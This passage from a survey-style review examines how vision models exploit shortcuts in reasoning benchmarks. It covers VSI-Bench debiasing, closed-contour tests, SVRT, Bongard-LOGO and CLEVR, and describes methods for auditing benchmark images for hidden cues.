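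*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models scored between about 1% and 9% without images, and takes this as evidence that few of its questions are answerable from the text. These scores suggest that the models' existing knowledge is rarely enough to answer the questions without the images, but they don't measure what a model could learn from similar questions and answers.

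### Is knowing the size of a dishwasher cheating?

To see which patterns mattered, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest on simple features of each question, such as the objects it mentions and how often each answer occurs. On questions about the size of an object, the forest scored 61.4, compared with 29.9 for always giving the most common answer. Nearly all of this came from the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in the videos average 90 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so "90" is nearly always a good answer. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, so the average is a poor guide to the size of any one light.

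Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Yang and colleagues regard knowledge of typical sizes as part of spatial reasoning, since people use it too. Someone who knows that a drinks can is about 12 cm tall can use it to judge the size of the objects around it. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 did well on VSI-Bench because it had learned the usual dimensions of things, and compares this knowledge to human rules of thumb.

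A test of whether a model can see how big something is should include objects whose size differs from the average for their kind. A model can answer "90 cm" for every dishwasher without looking at the image, but using a can to measure a table requires looking at both. Brown and colleagues recommend dropping kinds of object that hardly vary in size, or choosing examples so that sizes vary. Johnson and colleagues avoided the issue in CLEVR by using objects with no usual size or colour, so that general knowledge cannot help.

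### Removing the questions that a text-only model can answer

Brown and colleagues used their findings to make a smaller version of VSI-Bench, called VSI-Bench-Debiased. For each type of question, they wrote a filter that removes questions with predictable answers, such as those about objects close to the average size for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

They then retested the LLaVA-Video-7B model that they had trained on 10,000 similar questions:

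| | Original | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Score with video | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Score without video | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 |

The filters removed predictable questions, so the blind score was expected to fall. The score with video fell less, which is more informative because it widened the difference between the two scores. To check whether this came simply from having fewer questions, Brown and colleagues removed a random 54% of the questions in each of ten trials. The difference stayed at 12.4 on average, so the widening depended on which questions were removed.

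The difference widened from 19.2 to 26.0 for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, but it changed little for most of the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested and shrank slightly for one. It widened most for the two models with the highest original blind scores. One would expect this if those two had learned the patterns and the others had not, since removing a shortcut only affects models that use it.

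Brown and colleagues also tried an automatic method that removes the questions with the highest blind scores, reruns the test on the rest, and repeats, because removing some questions changes which of the others are predictable. When this method removed as many questions of each kind as the handwritten filters had, the difference widened to 14.5 and 14.7 in two runs, less than with the filters but more than with random removal.

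The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the smaller test measures a different mix of skills and its scores are not comparable with the original ones. Filtering can also create new patterns. For instance, if a designer removes most of the counting questions with the answer "2", "3" may become a good guess. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the Stress-Test on the smaller benchmark, so it is unclear how many learnable patterns remain.

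There is also no single correct list of questions to remove. Brown and colleagues used the language model and the random forest separately to choose questions for removal, and the two lists shared only 68 questions out of 1,132. The two methods ranked the questions differently, and although the lists also differed in length, the overlap was small even at equal lengths.

The original version remains in use. *Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts* (2026) trained models to reason better about space and used the full VSI-Bench of over 5,000 questions as its main test, with CV-Bench among the others. Testing a model without the videos before and after training would show how much of its improvement on VSI-Bench it could have made without seeing the rooms.

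## Finding image cues the designer missed

A text-only model cannot find cues in the pictures, so a designer has to search for them in other ways. Funke and colleagues describe such a search on their own test, which still had a shortcut even though they had made its wrong examples near copies of the right ones.

### Open and closed contours

The concept tested is whether a line forms a closed outline. Psychologists think people judge this partly by joining pieces of line across the whole shape, a process called contour integration. Funke and colleagues expected neural networks to struggle with the test because earlier research suggested networks mostly use small local details.

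The generator draws black lines on a grey picture 256 pixels wide, in these steps:

1. It chooses a number of segments from three to nine, picks that many points at random angles and distances around a centre, and joins them into a closed outline, the main contour.
2. It makes an open version by replacing one of the points with two, 20 to 50 pixels apart, and leaving a gap between them.
3. It adds 10 to 25 distracting lines, called flankers, which are the same in both versions. Each flanker has one or two straight segments, 32 to 64 pixels long.

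The open and closed versions have the same number of segments in the main contour and differ only near the gap. The random number of flankers also hides another cue, the number of free line ends. Every flanker has two free ends, and an open contour adds two more. A closed picture with 15 flankers therefore has 30 free ends, the same as an open picture with 14. If every number of flankers from 10 to 25 is equally likely, a solver that relied on a perfect count of free ends alone would be right only about 53% of the time.

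Nineteen people saw two pictures one after the other, each for a tenth of a second, and said which one contained a closed contour. They were right 88.39% of the time. Funke and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, the same pretrained network they used for SVRT, on 14,000 of the pictures, and it classified 99.95% of new ones correctly. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the people had only a glimpse of each picture. The network's high accuracy does not by itself show that it learned what a closed contour is.

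### Changing the pictures without retraining

To test that conclusion, Funke and colleagues gave the trained network 15 altered sets of 5,600 pictures each, with no further training.

| What changed | Number of sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Curved contours, 50 or 100 pixels across | 2 | high |
| More segments in the main contour | 1 | high |
| Different flankers, or none | 4 | high |
| Curved contours, 150 pixels across | 1 | moderately lower |
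| Lines without soft grey edges | 1 | lower |
| Line width | 3 | at or near chance |
| Line colour | 2 | at or near chance |
| Dashed curved contours | 1 | at or near chance |

For each set, they also reset the network's cutoff between "open" and "closed" to the value that gave the best score. Otherwise, a network that still told the classes apart could have scored badly just because all its outputs had shifted. The near-chance results therefore mean that the network's output barely distinguished open from closed.

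People had no such trouble with colour, scoring 90.52% on white lines, slightly more than on black ones. They did not take the other altered tests, but Funke and colleagues expect they would do well on all of them.

The generator normally draws each picture at four times its final size and then shrinks it, which leaves grey pixels along the lines. The network's accuracy fell on the set without these pixels, though a person would notice little difference. Checking pictures by eye can therefore miss details that affect a network's accuracy.

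These failures may mean that the network learned something other than closedness, or that it learned closedness only for thin black lines. Every line in the training pictures was black and 2.5 pixels thick, so the network had no examples showing that colour and thickness do not matter. Funke and colleagues take the failures as a sign that the network solves the task differently from people, but concede that it is hard to prove that the network does not understand the concept.

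### A network that sees only small patches

They next tested how well a model could do without tracing the contour. They used BagNet-33, a version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each less than 2% of the picture. It scores each patch for evidence of an open or closed contour and combines the scores. Although it cannot check whether two distant pieces of line belong to the same outline, its accuracy was close to 90%.

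BagNet-33 scores each patch separately, so Funke and colleagues could map which parts of an image contributed most to its classification. The strongest evidence for an open contour was often a short edge with a free end. Flanker segments were at least 32 pixels long, so a short edge with a free end almost always belonged to an open main contour. If no patch contained one, the contour was probably closed.

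Free ends and short edges each occur in both classes. Only their combination reveals the class, as the combination of horizontal and vertical position did in the star and moon pictures. BagNet-33 presumably doesn't reach 100% accuracy with this cue because some open contours have long segments on both sides of the gap.

The matched pairs could not prevent this shortcut, because opening a contour creates the free end on a short edge. The flaw was in the flankers, none of which had short segments with free ends. If some had, the same detail would have appeared in both classes.

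### Whether another network uses the cue

One of the altered sets happened to test this. Its "asymmetric" flankers each had one long segment and one short one, so short edges with free ends appeared in closed pictures too. BagNet-33 failed on this set, as expected if it relied on that cue. ResNet-50 still did well, so it must have learned mainly something else.

BagNet-33's success therefore proves that the pictures contain a shortcut, but not that ResNet-50 or any other model uses it. ResNet-50 may still use other shortcuts, because the asymmetric flankers rule out only one cue and the model still fails when line width or colour changes.

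Images that are not procedurally generated can also contain cues that mislead models. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical image benchmarks, searched 13,940 images for possible cues and flagged 5,645 instances of leftover text and 4,970 of visible markings or overlays. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and MedGemma-27B often mentioned such cues but were seldom misled by them, while GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B were misled more often.

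Training on the benchmark's pictures also affects which shortcuts a model can use. Large vision-language models usually have not trained on them, and *TopoPerception* (2025) argues that they can therefore mainly use shortcuts that a solver can work out from a single problem. A network trained on 14,000 of the pictures may well learn that a short edge with a free end means "open", but a general model would be unlikely to guess it.

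### The dispute over SVRT

It can be hard to tell a shortcut from the concept, as in the argument over the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT). François Fleuret and colleagues published its 23 problems in 2011. In each one, the solver sorts pictures of randomly drawn outlines into two classes that differ by a rule. In problem 1, the two shapes in a picture are either identical or different. In problem 9, the classes differ in whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two.

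Early networks handled rules about position much better than rules about sameness. *25 years of CNNs* (Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater, 2016) compared LeNet, from 1989, with GoogLeNet, from 2014, after training both on 20,000 pictures per class for each of 20 problems. On the problems that needed no comparison of shapes, LeNet averaged 95% and GoogLeNet almost 100%. On most of the others, both were close to chance, and GoogLeNet got exactly 50% on problem 1. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) tested nine small networks on each problem and found the same pattern. On problem 20, where one shape may be a mirror image of the other, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples, while people learned the rule from about six.

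At least one of the two networks in the 2016 study did well on problems 6, 8, 16 and 17, even though these appear to require comparing shapes. Stabinger and colleagues suspected that the generator had left some other pattern in the pictures. They made all the shapes identical in both classes of problems 6, 8 and 17, so that comparing shapes could no longer help, and retrained the networks. LeNet's accuracy hardly changed, going from 76% to 75% on problem 6 and from 94% to 95% on problem 8, so it had not been comparing shapes.

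In problem 6, a network may be able to classify many of the pictures from the positions of the shapes alone. Each picture has two pairs of identical shapes, and the question is whether the two shapes in one pair are as far apart as those in the other. Four shapes can form two pairs in only three ways, so a network could check all three for equal distances without comparing the shapes. At least one pairing always gives equal distances when the answer is yes, but this happens only by coincidence when the answer is no.

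In Problem 16, the solver must tell whether shapes on the right are copies or mirror images of those on the left. LeNet got 98% on pictures 64 pixels wide and 50% on pictures 128 pixels wide. Stabinger and colleagues took this to mean that drawing the shapes so small had left a pattern in the pixels that gave away the answer. That is plausible, but larger images also made sameness harder to learn in PSVRT, so the drop at the larger size is weaker evidence of an artefact than the test with identical shapes.

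Summarizing the 2016 study, Bohn, Hu and Ling (2019) report in *Few-Shot Abstract Visual Reasoning With Spectral Features* that simple pixel distribution patterns can solve a couple of SVRT's sameness problems. The 2016 study did not identify these patterns.

#### What ResNet-50's success means

With the largest training set, ResNet-50 scored above 90% on all 23 SVRT problems, which seemed to settle that networks without feedback or attention could learn them. Piater, Stabinger and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, read the individual scores off the published graph. The table gives some of these scores, in percent, by number of training pictures.

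| Problem | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 28,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: identical or not | 59 | 88 | 100 |
| 20: mirror image or not | 52 | 56 | 93 |
| 21: moved, turned and resized copy or not | 51 | 70 | 99 |
| 4: one shape inside the other or not | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all 23 | 77 | 90 | 99 |

When Funke and colleagues started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on photographs, accuracy fell only slightly on all the position problems except one, but it fell further on the sameness problems.

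Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks*, replied that success on SVRT's same-different problems probably reflects the dataset more than the networks' abilities. When the generator needs two different shapes, it draws both at random, and they are rarely even roughly similar. A solver can therefore call any two similar shapes identical and nearly always be right, without comparing them closely. They also suspect that a modest number of images may cover all the approximate shapes, so a network could succeed by memorising them.

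Piater and colleagues support the first point with the mistakes of a ResNet-50 that scored above 90% on problem 1. Some pairs of different shapes that it classified as identical shared a coarse feature, such as three sharp corners in each shape. These mistakes are consistent with the network comparing shapes only roughly, but any imperfect solver, including a person, would make most of its mistakes on similar shapes.

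To show that a stricter test is harder, Stabinger and colleagues built one that asks whether two of three small patterns are identical. Each pattern is three cells wide and made of random black and white cells. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50 that had also trained on photographs, needed about 3 million pictures to reach 98% accuracy. With only 50,000, its accuracy on new pictures was about 60%. The test penalises rough comparison, because a solver that missed differences of one or two cells would be right only about 88% of the time if the two classes were equally common.

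This test also uses a smaller network than the SVRT experiment, and its enlarged patterns of random cells look nothing like SVRT's drawn outlines. The result shows that success on SVRT does not carry over to every sameness task, but it does not show which difference was responsible. A cleaner experiment would keep SVRT's outlines and ResNet-50, and make the second shape in each "different" pair by slightly bending a copy of the first.

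A hand-built classifier that Fleuret and colleagues tested in 2011 gives some support to the view that certain SVRT problems are easy for reasons unrelated to reasoning. It used measurements such as the number of black pixels in parts of the picture, the distribution of edges and the frequency spectrum. With 10,000 training pictures, it reached 98% on problem 1 but only 50% on problem 21.

The spectrum probably explains much of that result. A frequency spectrum describes a picture as a sum of striped patterns, and its amplitudes record how strong each one is but not where its stripes fall. If a picture contains a shape and an exact copy of it a distance *d* away, the amplitudes for the pair equal those for the single shape multiplied by

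2 |cos(π **u** · **d**)|,

where **u** gives the direction and spacing of the stripes, and **d** is the shift from one shape to the other. This factor falls to zero at regular intervals, which two different shapes seldom produce. Bohn and colleagues exploited such regularities by smoothing the peaks in the amplitudes and training classifiers on the result. With ten labelled pictures, their best classifier reached 99.9% on problem 1, although on the original pictures it did no better than chance across the sameness problems. It scored only 55.3% on problem 20 and 50.3% on problem 21, where the second shape is not simply a shifted copy.

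It is debatable whether this counts as a shortcut, since detecting repetition comes close to testing the concept itself in problem 1. But a high score on problem 1 does not mean that a system can recognise sameness in general, because the same method scores near chance on problems 20 and 21.

Another test is to change the style of the shapes. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Puebla and Bowers trained convolutional networks on problem 1 and tested them on other kinds of figure. The networks did well on figures that resembled the training shapes but often failed on the same question with lines or arrows, so what they had learned about "same" depended on the look of the training pictures.

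ResNet-50's success refutes the claim that a network without feedback cannot solve SVRT's sameness problems. However, the reply and the tests with new shapes give good reason to doubt that a high score means the network has learned a general rule. These results do not settle what networks can learn in principle, and later papers reach more optimistic conclusions, including *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) and *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025).

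### An order for checking the images

A designer can run four kinds of check, and it makes sense to begin with the cheapest.

#### Single-cue classifiers

The generator already records many possible cues, such as the number of objects, their sizes and positions, the total line length and the number of free ends. A designer can train a small classifier on each. With 5,600 test pictures, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 0.7 points, so even the 53% available from counting free ends would stand out. With 100 pictures, chance typically moves the score by 5 points, and the cue would be too small to detect.

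Pairs of cues need checking too, because neither free ends nor short edges would have looked suspicious alone. Thirty measurements make 435 pairs, which a computer can test quickly. A good score proves that a cue is informative and shows roughly how informative it is, but a poor score rules out only the cues that the designer thought to measure.

Another easy check is to hide part of the problem. In one set of generated matrix puzzles, the solver sees eight panels and chooses which of eight options completes the pattern. Piater and colleagues report that a network that saw only the options got 22% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The options must therefore contain some information about the answer, although we can't tell from this score what it is.

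#### Local models

A network like BagNet-33 can find cues the designer missed, and its patch scores show where in the image to look for them. If the concept depends on the whole image, high accuracy from small patches shows that the benchmark contains a shortcut. Testing several patch sizes helps show how large the cue is.

A low score from BagNet-33 is much less informative, because the model adds up evidence from separate patches. It could find a cue such as total ink, but not one that depends on how distant objects are arranged. In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) speculate that SVRT's problem 15, which asks whether four shapes are identical, contains a cue of the second kind. Identical shapes may form a square and different ones a trapezoid, so a network could answer from the layout without comparing the shapes.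 The evidence is mixed, since GoogLeNet scored 50% on this problem but did very well on others about layout.

*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives clearer evidence that seeing more of an image can encourage shortcuts. Networks that saw the whole image in full detail did well on problems like those in training but worse on longer ones. A network that took detailed glimpses of small areas and saw the rest blurred stayed accurate on the longer problems.

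A designer can test the audit by planting a known cue. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* describes a suitable one, a three-pixel line in the top left corner that is red for one class and blue for the other and appears in 30% of each class's training images. Used alone, the cue gives an accuracy of 65%. If the audit misses this cue, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

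#### Altered generators

Once a check has found a suspicious cue, the designer can change the generator so that the cue no longer predicts the answer, then retest the same trained network. The asymmetric flankers separated BagNet-33 from ResNet-50 this way. Of the four checks, this one tests most directly whether a particular network depends on a particular cue. If accuracy stays high, the network did not need the cue, but a drop could mean either that the network relied on the cue or that the new pictures are unfamiliar. Training a new network on the altered pictures helps show whether the task itself has become harder.

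*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) describes a cue that the designers found in their generated test. Each trial shows two sample scenes and two candidate answers, and the right answer has the same colour or size relation as the samples. Within each sample and the right answer, all the objects had the same shape, while the wrong answer mixed shapes. A model could therefore choose the candidate with uniform shapes and ignore colour and size. The designers rebuilt the wrong answer with a single shape, so that only the relation distinguished the two candidates.

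A designer who doesn't suspect a particular cue can instead remove the concept and train a new network, as Stabinger and colleagues did by making all the shapes identical. Accuracy above chance then shows that another cue exists and roughly how strong it is, but not what it is. The test can also miss a cue that is removed along with the concept, so if making the shapes identical had erased the leftover pattern, the problem would have looked sound.

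Cues can also vary in how reliably they predict the label. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) sets the probability that an object's texture matches its label, so a designer can vary this reliability and see when networks begin to depend on texture.

#### Matched-image controls

The most demanding check uses pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, such as the open and closed versions of one contour, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both pictures right. A model that bases its answer only on the flankers gives the same answer to both versions, so it scores 50% on individual pictures but 0% on pairs.

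A good score on pairs shows that the model responds to something in the edited region, but not necessarily to the concept. A model could also score well by using a cue that always accompanies the concept, such as the free end on a short edge.

The editing can also leave traces, such as a faint seam where a program removed an object. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which edits cues out of images, describes a useful check. For each dataset and type of edit, the researchers inspect 100 random pairs for faults such as halos, leftover cues and new objects. If more than 5% fail, they revise the settings and inspect again. The sample is fairly small, though. If 8% of all pairs were faulty, it would still pass about 18% of the time.

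People checking pictures by eye find only the cues they can see, and they would have missed the grey pixels along Funke and colleagues' lines. The designer should therefore also train a network to tell edited pictures from unedited ones that show the same answer.

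## Choosing held-out test sets and reading the scores

An audit finds only the cues that someone thinks to look for, so a benchmark probably still contains some shortcuts afterward. Test problems drawn in the same way as the training problems cannot reveal these shortcuts, so benchmarks also need held-out test sets that differ from the training problems in a way the designers choose. A network that has learned the concept should still solve the held-out problems, while one that has learned something narrower may not.

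### Bongard-LOGO's four test sets

Nie and colleagues divided Bongard-LOGO's 12,000 problems into 9,300 for training, 900 for validation, and 1,800 for testing, with the test problems split into four sets. In each problem, the solver sees six positive and six negative images and has to sort a new image into one of the two groups.

| Test set | Problems | What is new | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
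| Longer programs | 600 | Free-form shapes with one more stroke than the longest in training | 600 |
| New shape pairs | 480 | Pairs of designed shapes, such as a fan and a trapezoid | 480 |
| New attribute pairs | 400 | Pairs of attributes that training covered only separately | 20 |
| Held-out attribute | 320 | "Have eight straight lines", alone or with another attribute | 16 |

Each test set is only a small step beyond the training problems. Nie and colleagues added just one stroke because that was already difficult for the models they tested. They held out "eight straight lines" because training included similar attributes with other numbers of lines, so extending the idea to eight should be easy. Failure on such a small step is informative, but success would not show that a model could manage a larger one.

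The sets also hold out less than their names suggest. The two attribute sets use the same 627 designed shapes as the training problems. For instance, a shape with eight straight sides may well appear in training as an example of "symmetric", even though no training problem is about its number of sides.

The last column of the table matters as much as the number of problems. The 400 problems on new attribute pairs cover only 20 pairs. If a network's accuracy varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 20 pairs is uncertain by about 10/√20 = 2.2 points, however many problems the generator makes for each pair. The problem is worse for the held-out attribute, because all 16 concepts include the same attribute. The score shows how well a network performs on eight straight lines, but not how well it would have performed if the designers had held out "convex"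 instead.

### The scores from 2020

Nie and colleagues trained eight models, three times each. This table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five of those models, along with the scores of the people the researchers tested. Guessing gives 50%.

| Solver | Training | Longer programs | New shape pairs | New attribute pairs | Held-out attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Baseline, no pretraining | 75.4 | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
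| Meta-Baseline, pretrained | 81.2 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| ProtoNet | 73.3 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 65.4 |
| WReN | 78.7 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 61.4 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Careful people | | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Hasty people | | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

ProtoNet and the two versions of Meta-Baseline turn each image into a list of numbers. They average the lists for the positive images and for the negative images separately, then put the test image in the group with the nearer average. They are also trained on many small problems, each with its own examples, to learn how to learn from twelve images, which is called meta-learning.

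The best score on each set was between 64% and 73%. Random guessing would get half the answers right, so these scores make the models look closer to human performance than they were. If a model or person solves some problems and guesses on the rest, they solve a share 2*a* − 1 of the problems, where *a* is their accuracy. By this measure, the best models solved 28% of the problems with new attribute pairs and 47% of those with new shape pairs, while careful people solved 81% and 99%.

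Even the best model solved only 81.2% of its own training problems, so part of its difficulty did not come from new concepts. WReN, a network built for matrix puzzles that compares images in pairs, scored 78.7% in training and 50.1% on longer programs. If each of the 600 problems supplies two test images, chance typically moves a 50% score by about 1.4 points, so WReN's result on longer programs is indistinguishable from guessing. It would have ranked above ProtoNet on training score alone.

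#### The human scores

The human scores come from 12 people, who each tried 20 problems from each test set. They first received a description of each problem type and detailed instructions, which normally took 30 to 60 minutes to absorb. Nie and colleagues then split them into two groups of six by how long they spent on the instructions and the problems. The slower group was called "experts" and the faster one "amateurs", although neither label refers to previous training.

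This split makes people look better than the average of all 12 would. That average was about 90% on longer programs, 95% on new shape pairs and 81% on the attribute problems, where one human score covers both sets. The groups are also small. The six careful people's scores on longer programs varied by 7.0 points, so their average of 92.1% is uncertain by about three points.

The main finding holds despite these uncertainties, since the best model scored more than 20 points below the careful group on every set. They matter more for comparisons with the hasty group on the two sets of attribute problems. A variant of Meta-Baseline that Nie and colleagues describe in an appendix averaged about 69% on those two sets, close to the hasty group's 71%.

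### Separating seeing from reasoning

A low score can mean that a network cannot find the rule or that it cannot process the drawings well enough to apply a rule. Nie and colleagues used two controls to distinguish these two causes.

In the first test, mentioned earlier, the same kind of image network learned "convex" or "have two parts" directly from 14,000 positive and 14,000 negative images, and reached about 97% on new ones. So the network can detect an attribute when it is trained on that attribute directly. This doesn't quite isolate reasoning, though, because a network trained only on convexity can specialise in that one property, whereas the problems require a description of each image that works for any of 25 attributes.

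The other control was a version of the benchmark consisting solely of 12,000 free-form problems. Stroke type always matters in these problems, so a solver no longer has to work out whether it does. The best score on longer programs rose from 66.3% to 74.5%, still well below people's 92.1%, and the best training score rose from 81.2% to 96.4%. Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of conflict over which features matter.

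But the change also gave the networks far more free-form problems to train on. The full benchmark has 3,600 free-form problems, 600 of which are in the test set, so training included at most 3,000. The free-form version has more than three times as many free-form problems in total. Keeping the number of free-form training problems the same would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the conflict.

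WReN scored 74.5% in this version, though its score varied by 4.0 points between runs. Nie and colleagues had attributed its failure on the full benchmark to its lack of meta-learning, but on free-form problems alone it beat every meta-learning method. The ordinary convolutional network scored 79.9% in training and 49.8% in the test.

#### Better methods on the same problems

Because a generator records the program behind every shape, it also allows a kind of training that photographs don't. For the variant of Meta-Baseline in the appendix, Nie and colleagues first trained the network to write out the drawing commands for each picture, then trained it on the problems. It scored 68.2% on longer programs, 75.7% on new shape pairs, 67.4% on new attribute pairs and 71.5% on the held-out attribute. Its gain over the pretrained Meta-Baseline was 6.8 points on the held-out attribute, about twice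 its gain on any other set. That makes sense if the network had learned to describe a drawing stroke by stroke, which would make it easier to count eight lines.

Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023), in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, argue that earlier tests underestimated neural networks because the models described each of the twelve images in a problem separately, without considering what the images have in common. To fix this, they take each number in the description, subtract its mean over the twelve images and divide by its standard deviation. For example, if one number measures how jagged the lines are and all twelve images are about equally jagged, the subtraction removes jaggedness as a reason for calling two images alike, and other features, such as how elongated the shape is, count for more.

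This adjustment needs no training, and it improved several existing methods by up to 5 to 10 points. Raghuraman and colleagues then added a network that processes all the examples together. They trained it on subsets of a problem's examples, with a few labels deliberately wrong, to predict the dividing line that a standard classifier finds from the full set. The network averaged 75.3% over the four Bongard-LOGO test sets, compared with 66.8% for the best of the original methods and 70.7% for the variant that learned to write drawing commands.

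So the 2020 scores were evidence about particular training methods as well as neural networks in general. Pretraining on web images did not close the gap either. A method based on CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions, averaged 58.3% on Bongard-LOGO. Raghuraman and colleagues attributed CLIP's weakness on these line drawings to how little the drawings resemble its training images, and trained their own image network from scratch.

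#### Giving the solver the rule

Another way to separate seeing from reasoning is to give the solver the rule, as Langenfeld and colleagues did with Bongard's original puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually sort the drawings when given the right rule, but it found the rule on its own in fewer than half of the problems. In problem 75, a triangle sits on the concave side of an arc in one group and on the convex side in the other. The model had handled earlier problems about concavity and about triangles at least as well as people, but it never proposed the rule that combines the two.

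Letting the model write programs helped with some kinds of puzzle and hurt with others. Given the correct rule, the model sorted 79.2% of the drawings in spatial problems correctly using programs alone, compared with 74.4% when reasoning in words. On number problems, it scored 75.6% with programs and 87.8% with words. Langenfeld and colleagues point out that many number problems require breaking a drawing into parts in a way that is hard to express in code.

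The system that combines words and programs leads the human average by four problems, which is less than the uncertainty in the marking. One rater accepted 56 of the system's 100 answers and the other accepted 58, but only 52 were accepted by both. If one rater's approval had been enough, the total would have been 62. These counts include problem 1, which the comparison with people leaves out.

### Swapping the colours

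Bongard-LOGO's test sets contain concepts that are new to the network. A designer can also keep the concepts the same but break a link between them that held throughout training, as Johnson and colleagues did with CLEVR. This directly tests whether a network has learned a shortcut.

Johnson and colleagues made two new versions of the CLEVR dataset. In Condition A, every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swapped colours. Spheres could have any of the eight colours in both conditions. They trained their networks on Condition A only and tested them on both.

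On questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder, the best network's accuracy fell from 85% in Condition A to 51% in Condition B. Shape had become a shortcut to colour, since knowing that an object is a cube rules out half the colours in Condition A. A network that chose only among the four colours it had seen on cubes would get every cube in Condition B wrong. The best network was still right about half the time, so it was relying partly on the object's actual colour and partly on its shape.

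Accuracy on the colour of spheres was about the same in both conditions, so the altered pictures as a whole had not become harder to read. Without this comparison, a drop in accuracy might just mean that the pictures were unfamiliar, as with the closed-contour test. The effect was smaller on questions about the material of cubes and cylinders, where the best network's accuracy fell from 90% to 81% and the other networks' accuracy did not fall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that having seen both metal cubes and red metal objects was enough for the networks to recognise a red metal cube.

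The generator for the standard CLEVR dataset chooses shape and colour independently, so a network cannot use one to predict the other. To measure how strongly a network would rely on a link between them, a designer has to add one deliberately, as Johnson and colleagues did.

### Same and different in new shapes

The colour swap kept the same cubes and cylinders. A further test keeps only the relation and changes what the objects look like. The networks in Puebla and Bowers's 2022 study often failed it.

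A follow-up paper, *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, tested whether newer designs would do better. It trained six kinds of network on SVRT's problem 1, ten times each, until they reached about 99% accuracy on new pictures of the same type. One was ResNet-50, and the others had extra components for picking out objects, directing attention or storing information. It then tested them on 14 sets of 5,600 pictures with different shapes.

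Five of the six learned the original task. Three of those, all with some way of attending to separate objects, tended to do better than ResNet-50 on its lowest-scoring sets. But none did well on every set, as a network that had learned sameness in general should. The sixth network never scored above chance. Further tests showed that it could learn the task only when each of the two objects was centred in its own image.

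#### A success that depends on the training shapes

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* reports a better result with a vision transformer, which can compare any part of an image directly with any other. The researchers took a transformer already trained on images and captions with CLIP and trained it further on one of four kinds of object: the squiggly outlines from SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. Each test set used objects that the network had not seen. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs, in percent.

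| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Both networks appeared to have learned "same or different" when scored on their own test sets. The network trained on squiggles could judge sameness in all four sets. The network trained on photographs scored 100% on new photographs but 50.0% on squiggles, which is no better than guessing.

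The likely explanation is a shortcut. Two different coloured shapes always differed in colour and texture as well as outline, so a network could solve the task by comparing colours. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, so the network must compare outlines, which also works on coloured shapes. The researchers found that such transformers tend to compare colour or texture when they can. A badly placed cutoff between "same" and "different" also caused some of the failures, but not all.

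The 97% to 99% scores are medians, and for the network trained on squiggles, one run in five did much worse on the new objects, though it differed from the others only in its random seed. Objects also counted as "same" only when they were identical pixel for pixel, so the scores do not show that the network would recognise a rotated or resized copy.

#### A success that depends on the training method

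*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* uses shape sets from Puebla and Bowers to test small convolutional networks like those that failed on PSVRT. With ordinary training on ten kinds of shape at once, the networks mostly stayed at chance, even on new pictures of those ten kinds.

The researchers then presented exactly the same pictures as a series of short exercises. In each exercise, the network adjusts its weights slightly after seeing 4 to 10 labelled pictures of one kind of shape, and then answers questions about three more. The training procedure looks for starting weights from which one such small adjustment works well for every kind of shape. In symbols, it minimises

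Σ L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)),

where θ stands for the starting weights, L_t for the error on shape set t, and α for the size of the adjustment. Ordinary training minimises Σ L_t(θ), the error before any adjustment.

With this method, a network with six convolutional layers was nearly perfect on the kinds of shape it had trained on. The researchers then left out one kind of shape at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing kind. Accuracy was about 95% or better for every kind except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were the hardest, but the network still did better than chance on them, whereas the much larger ResNet-50 had scored at chance on them in the 2022 study.

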